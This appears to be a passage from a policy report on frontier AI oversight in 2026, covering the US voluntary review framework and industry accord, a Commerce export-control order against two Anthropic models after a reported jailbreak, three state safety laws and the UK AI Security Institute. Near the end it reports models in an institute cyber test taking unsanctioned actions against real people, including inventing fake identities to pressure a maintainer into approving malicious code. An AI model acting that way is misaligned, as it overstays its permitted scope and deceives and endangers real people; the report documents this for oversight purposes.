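Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September later found that the final text had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. The White House replied that it was still working with industry on implementation. The framework may provide for private reports to the government, but other countries would then depend on it to pass on warnings.

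### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Trump's new official name for AI was "super intelligence", and he signed an order the same day directing agencies to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

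The accord commits each company to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team makes sure that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether they do. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from both and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

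The accord is broader than the June order because it covers training as well as release and includes biological and chemical dangers, but its enforcement is much weaker. According to the National Law Review, the accord creates no penalty and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also does not require companies to publish their audits. The table applies the four questions from the start of this report to each layer.

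| Layer | Must the company act? | Must it show what it did? | Can anyone check? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Only by its own promise | To its own team and its auditor | The team and the auditor | The company promises to fix the problem |
| Internal team | Only by its own promise | To the board committee | The committee, through the team's reports | The committee may step in |
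| External auditor | Only by its own promise | The auditor reports to the committee, not to the public | No agency approves the auditor or its methods | No stated consequence for a bad audit |
| Board committee | Only by its own promise | To nobody outside the company | Nobody outside has a right to | Lost reputation, if outsiders find out |

The external audit is the most valuable layer because it lets an outsider see the evidence. But the accord describes the auditor's task only as assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer that set itself a lax limit on help with biological weapons, and reliably enforced it, could pass. Financial auditors, by contrast, apply accounting standards that their clients did not write. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and establish standards, which may close this gap, but the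 companies under audit would be writing those standards.

The accord also sets no qualifications or standard of independence for auditors, and it does not stop a company from choosing and paying its own. The National Law Review noted soon after the signing that the accord did not identify the auditors. Naming them would be useful evidence of follow-through, but the terms of their access would matter more, including whether they could examine a model during training and publish critical findings.

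Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Congress could do this quite easily by requiring the audits and setting minimum standards for auditors. The signatories would find it awkward to oppose duties they had called critical to a safe future.

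### The case for an invitation

Officials can act quickly if they do not need a new law. They had a written review process within 60 days of the June order, whereas the EU could not enforce its duties on frontier models during the first year those duties applied. Inviting companies to take part may also bring better cooperation. Companies know far more about their models than officials do, and a company that expects a fine has reasons to disclose as little as the law allows. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents major software and AI developers, welcomed the order's voluntary and phased approach.

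Supporters also argue that a fixed rule would soon be out of date. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement for effective controls and independent tests may age better than detailed instructions on how to build a model. This is a good argument for general standards, but it does not show that they should be voluntary. The EU's requirement that models be evaluated by state-of-the-art methods is just as general, and it is binding.

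Frazier and Rozenshtein defend the order on the grounds that officials will want access to dangerous models anyway, and without a formal process they will get it through back channels, on terms that vary from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". This argument supports having a settled procedure, even a voluntary one, but the White House weakened the argument considerably by keeping the procedure secret.

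### Licensing in all but name

The framework was criticized both by people who want stricter oversight and by people who want less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier oversight, wanted a civilian agency to do the work instead of the national security apparatus. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

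Thierer's phrase is wrong as a description of the law, because under the June order a company may release a model without telling anyone. But he is concerned about pressure outside the law, which could plausibly build up. Customers might come to expect government review before they buy. Officials also help choose which firms get early access to a powerful model, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that they could use such a power against companies in conflict with the administration.

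The government had already shown that it could penalise a company for refusing a request. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. The dispute was about the terms of military use, so it is evidence that officials can punish a developer, but not that they would do so for declining a safety review.

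The administration's main reply is the no-licensing clause. The White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Neither reply fully addresses Thierer's objection, which is about informal pressure. Publishing the framework would address more of it, because companies could then see what officials may ask for and object when they ask for more.

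Secrecy also favours the companies that the White House briefed, which could comment on a draft and know roughly what a reviewer will want. Other developers must decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, as Semafor pointed out in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from both left and right was calling for the framework to be published.

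### What other governments can get from it

American officials may see more of the leading models before release than any other government does, but it is less clear whether they can share what they learn. The order makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and Axios could not establish whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The EU's confidentiality rules also limit sharing, but a foreign regulator can at least read the AI Act. It could hardly accept an American review in place of its own when the benchmark is classified and the procedure is unpublished.

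Voluntary review is also a weak basis for a lasting international commitment. Trump's order gives officials no power to make companies follow limits on training or release that the United States has agreed with other governments, and a later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's. An agreement to share test results would require much less government authority, because developers already let CAISI test their models, but it would still depend on developers being willing to continue.

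## The June 2026 export-control order on two Anthropic models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that its voluntary review scheme did not authorise any licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for two new Anthropic models. The requirement, which lasted 18 days, is the best evidence so far of what the American government can do outside that scheme when officials think a model on the market is dangerous.

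### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. The American government and the UK's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

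Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, reported a jailbreak, or a way of getting past the model's safeguards, in Fable 5. An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while its older models stayed available.

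On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

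By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more requests that are harmless. It had also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments went beyond the 30-day review in the executive order.

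### How serious the danger was

David Sacks, whose phone call had delayed the June executive order, made the government's case publicly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claims that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a grave jailbreak, that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model, and that the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. HSF Kramer cites a report that a Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified government systems.

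This reasoning deserves some weight. If officials believed that any subscriber could soon use such abilities against systems they had not yet repaired, they had good reason to act on incomplete evidence, because they could reverse a shutdown within days but not a successful attack.

Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It later acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every other model it tested, including weaker and rival ones, could do the same.

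Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but its account has some support from officials. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because another company's public model had the same capabilities. This suggests that officials overestimated the danger, though it doesn't show that they were unreasonable to worry on 12 June.

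The procedure is harder to defend. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, does this kind of work. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but the government has not published an assessment showing that these did.

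Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had celebrated the order. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, and it became weaker two weeks later, when the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

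### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

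- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

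Section 744.22 is a poor match for an order that also covered Canadian programmers and French hospitals. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the risk from foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. Section 4817 is not tied to particular countries, but under either provision Commerce had to show that using a model counts as exporting it.

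People who use Fable 5 over the internet send requests and receive answers, but the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, never leave the company's servers. Export law covers technology sent abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code, and companies have relied on that advice since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

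The government has two possible answers. One is that access can leak the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the regulations do not treat giving an ordinary finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code.

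Rozenshtein raised the other answer, that some of the model's replies may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking those replies, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them. The legal argument therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the security argument. Writing before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, called that authority novel and uncertain.

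Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada who could no longer use Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, which left the court little to cancel. The court does not appear to have ruled on the legal questions, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

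### Reactions abroad

The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was still evaluating them, according to The Next Web. This was probably the order's most direct harm to coordination on frontier safety, since one government's safety measure interrupted an ally's safety tests. Allied defenders also had to wait longer for access than American ones, because the exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5 for partners abroad.

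The European Commission avoided condemning the order outright. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, acknowledged that the new models raise serious cybersecurity concerns (Kroet). But he said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and that the episode showed why Europe needs more technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). In one statement, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called for cooperation on powerful models and for quick adoption of a package to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology.

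Politicians were blunter. In France, Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Several politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe.

Christakis argues convincingly that the order distinguished between Americans and foreigners because export law does. The administration reportedly first asked for a pause that would have applied to Americans as well. But it had no obvious legal power to stop Americans from using an American model, and export law was the strongest tool immediately available. Christakis still criticises the distinction as a security filter, because it would have let an American criminal keep the model while a French defender of critical infrastructure lost it.

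Business customers worried about reliability. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expected users to conclude that the government could also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Companies already hesitated to commit to one developer in case a rival released something better, and they now had another reason to buy from several.

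Nearly all of this evidence comes from statements made in the first days, and it doesn't show that customers left or that governments spent more on their own models. The Commission had presented its sovereignty package before the order, so the order can at most have helped it advance. Past export controls are a reason to expect a larger effect. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. He adds that loose controls let dangerous technology leak to rivals. A frontier model costs far more to build than night-vision equipment, so most countries could not respond to an 18-day interruption by building their own replacements for American models. They might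 instead buy from several suppliers or use the Chinese models that anyone can download.

### A compulsory power in reserve

The episode makes the contrast between American and European oversight look smaller. The US government forced a frontier model off the market worldwide about two months before the EU could enforce its duties on model developers. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer skipped the voluntary review, and that companies now knew this. His remark comes close to a threat to penalise developers that decline the review.

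OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the threat of export controls can work even when the government sends no letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). Nobody had publicly invoked a law that required the company to wait.

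However, the EU gives developers safeguards that this power lacks. Companies can read their duties under the AI Act in advance, and the Commission must hear them before it imposes a fine. HSF Kramer's lawyers warn that staying out of the voluntary US scheme is now risky, but Anthropic had taken part in the testing that officials wanted, which suggests that joining doesn't guarantee protection either. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, accepts that voluntary frameworks may need coercive tools, but objects that the government disabled a model it had already reviewed, using a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries.

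### What another government could adopt

A foreign regulator trying to match the American order would have had almost nothing to copy. Lutnick named two models, but the government did not publish a capability threshold, a test for how serious a jailbreak is, or the conditions for getting a licence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control based on technical parameters, so that all developers would know what worries the government. Other governments could then adopt the same parameters or dispute them.

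The nearest thing to a common standard is a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Regulators in any country could use such a scale, whether their rules were voluntary or binding. They would need to check the scores themselves, since developers have an incentive to rate their own failures as minor.

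HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. In June, Americans lost access to the models along with foreigners because the company could not tell them apart. A developer that can tell them apart could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, which would give other governments a much stronger reason to pay for models of their own.

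## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Federal review of frontier AI models is voluntary, but three states have imposed binding duties on developers. Governors signed these laws in California in September 2025, in New York that December and in Illinois in July 2026. A developer can face a state penalty for failing to publish a safety framework. The Trump administration wants to override such laws, so their future depends on Congress and the courts as well as the states.

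### What the three laws require

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), supplied the template. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each company must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of internal use. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

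The company still chooses its own danger thresholds, but it breaks the law if it ignores its published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, copy most of this. Both also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has registered by filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the state's administrative costs. This resembles a licence, but neither act makes the company wait for official approval.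 The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's office can also add reporting requirements without a new statute.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
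| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

Published summaries disagree on some of these points. SB 53 names no starting date, so it took effect under California's default rule on 1 January 2026. CSIS gives the date as January 2027, which is when the state's first yearly report on incidents is due. The enacted Illinois text requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, but CSIS lists the deadline as 15 days, as in California. New York's law was amended after the governor first signed it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New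 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so descriptions of the 2025 text are out of date.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty is 0.015% of a $20 billion turnover, while the EU's maximum is 3%. The acts also don't let state officials test a model, block its release or order its recall. On the four questions from the start of this report, the state laws are strong on requiring a company to act and to show what it did, but those in California and New York are weak on whether anyone can check.

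### How the outside audit survived in Illinois

California and New York both dropped proposals for compulsory outside audits, according to CSIS. California legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's original bill included the same requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was not in the law the governor signed. Both states now require a developer only to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, so a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

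Illinois legislators had already considered a yearly audit in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. This time they kept the audit after making several concessions. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, describes amendments that clarified who may act as an auditor, what the audit must include and how the company can protect its secrets. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. These changes probably made the audit easier for developers to accept, though opposition may simply have been weaker in Illinois than in California, where many developers have their headquarters.

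SB 315 sets stricter terms for auditors than the White House Accord does. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

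A developer that faithfully followed a lax framework could still pass the audit, as it could under the federal accord. State officials are entitled only to a redacted report. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet settled what these are for frontier safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the later start gave the field about a year and a half to build the expertise.

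If the audits work, people outside Illinois will benefit too. A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for Illinois, so an audit done for the state would cover the same framework that applies to the developer's models in other countries. Foreign officials could read the published version of the audit.

### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In 2025 Congress considered including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large tax and spending bill, but dropped the proposal. The moratorium would have left frontier developers with no binding state or federal safety law, because Congress was not offering a federal one.

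President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. The second argument is difficult while Congress has no frontier-safety statute for state laws to contradict. The White House therefore still needed legislation, and in March 2026 it recommended a light national law that would displace existing and future state laws.

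A bipartisan House proposal followed in June, apparently the draft of the Great American AI Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would also write existing federal programmes into law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a June bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as an example of bipartisan support for a compulsory risk framework for frontier developers. Combining pre-emption with such a framework would be very different from the 2025 moratorium, because it would replace three state duties with a national one. Whether that strengthened oversight would depend on whether the federal duty included something like the Illinois audit.

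All three state laws allow officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state's rules on reporting incidents. A developer that chooses to follow the federal text then violates state law if it fails to comply, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable. Illinois sets the strictest condition, since the federal text must also require comparable outside audits. The unpublished White House framework is therefore a poor candidate for designation.

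### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the new Congress convenes in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it should be far less likely to pre-empt state laws, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable for harm their systems cause and leave state law in place.

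Passing any of this will be difficult. Democrats will have fewer than the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, and far fewer than the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the 60-vote rule favours bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, but a president who has opposed binding safety mandates would still have to sign it. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January, so sponsors of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce them.

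Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a reason for Democrats to settle for light federal rules. But Democrats may prefer to wait, since the state laws remain in force if Congress does nothing. The administration can also wait, because the election did not affect the December order or its task force. A court ruling against one of the three laws would considerably weaken the Democrats' position.

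### Patchwork or foundation

The California, New York and Illinois laws are close to a single standard on frontier safety, although opponents of state laws say that companies will face dozens of conflicting rulebooks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois act as adding to an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws share a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. No state forbids what another requires, so a developer can satisfy all three laws by writing one framework, meeting the shortest reporting deadline and hiring an auditor. The added burden is mostly duplicate filing and fees.

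The complaint could become stronger. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, and a frontier bill in Michigan defines covered developers by how much they spend on computing power rather than how much they use. A few more differences like this would make a common standard hard to maintain.

Supporters answer that Congress has left the states little choice. When he signed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to be passing similar laws, Capitol News Illinois reported. CSIS adds that the states have shown which rules can pass. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that included a power to shut models down, and a year later he signed the milder SB 53. This is useful evidence of what politicians and companies will accept, but it gives little indication of which rules reduce risk, because only California's law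 is in force, and it has been for less than a year.

Foreign governments may also wonder whose position counts when Washington favours voluntary review and three large states impose duties. The lack of a federal statute would weaken American negotiators even if the states had done nothing. State laws at least give negotiators practices to build on, but negotiators can hardly present them as an American contribution while the Justice Department has orders to challenge such laws in court.

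Foreign regulators looking for American rules to recognise could start with the state acts, which are public. The EU would probably not treat these laws as equivalent to its own, because their fines are at most $3 million and they give regulators no power to test models. It might more easily accept one part of a state's regime, such as an Illinois audit, as evidence in its own assessments.

### What a state can do abroad

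The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for any agreement or compact with a foreign power. A binding federal treaty can also override state law. If the United States joined a treaty that limited training runs, California could not join separately or enforce a conflicting rule.

States can also make looser arrangements with foreign governments. California and Quebec linked their carbon markets in 2014, so companies in one could use the other's emission permits. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, and a federal district court ruled the next year that the arrangement was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. In 2024 California's privacy agency signed a declaration of cooperation with its French counterpart. Neither example concerns frontier safety, but a state AI office could use the same kind of declaration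 to compare audit methods or agree on a common incident report form.

Exchanging the reports themselves is harder. California and Illinois let officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but neither law mentions foreign recipients. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities". The phrase is not limited to American bodies, so the office could arguably send reports directly to British or European authorities. Nobody has tested this reading, because New York's reporting duty does not start until January 2027.

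People have already carried ideas across borders without any formal arrangement. CSIS thinks the state laws resemble the EU's code more because some of the same people were involved in both than because of a Brussels effect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead the code's work on transparency and co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

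A state can also recognise foreign rules in its own law. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. SB 315's equivalence rule covers only federal texts. Illinois could extend it to EU rules without negotiating with the EU, but developers that relied on it would then be following rules that Illinois legislators did not write and could not amend.

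## The United Kingdom: a state testing institute without power to compel

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. Its influence over them comes mainly from the AI Security Institute, a government body set up in November 2023 to test models for dangerous capabilities. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The institute has access to unreleased models only if developers agree, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model without letting the institute test it.

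### How the institute gets access

The institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or fine a developer for refusing access.

In return, developers get skilled testers and an outside opinion that customers may trust more than the company's own. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the institute, the US government and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the models' safeguards. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Amazon's researchers still reported a jailbreak within days, so a clean result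 from the institute is useful but does not guarantee that the safeguards will hold.

The institute publishes some of its findings, but no statute requires it to. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had provided early access to their latest models, the minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which models the institute has not tested.

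### What voluntary access has delivered

The institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview is an example of what this access can produce. Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release, so few outsiders could check the company's claims about it. The institute tested the model on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

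The institute also estimated that AI performance on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. It did not know whether the latest models marked a lasting acceleration or were exceptions. It had limited how much text a model could process on each task, so its tests probably understated what the models could do.

These results gave other governments evidence about a model that most of them could not examine. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The newer version appeared a month after the original under the same name, so a law that required testing only when a company launched a new model could miss the improvement.

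The institute has also been open about its own failures. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. The institute reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found that in 10 of them a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In one run, Mythos 5 invented online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

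The institute published its first report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It accepted that it had partly enabled the behaviour by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. The report was faster and more public than California requires of developers, who have 15 days to report an incident privately to the state. But the institute was reporting on its own test, and it has no comparable right to learn about an incident inside a company.

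### The Mythos 5.1 case

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it to the institute, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

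Anthropic has given little explanation. According to tbreak, it said at launch that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He said the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, and cited its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

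Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share newer models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The purpose was to secure US systems first, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

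If the official is right, the policy probably covered Mythos 5.1 too, though neither company has said so. The institute's earlier access fits such a policy if American testers always went first. But officials in London told the Financial Times that they feared a new trend, so they evidently did not see the delay as routine.

| Model in 2026 | Release | Access for the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested before release |
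| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Tested before release |
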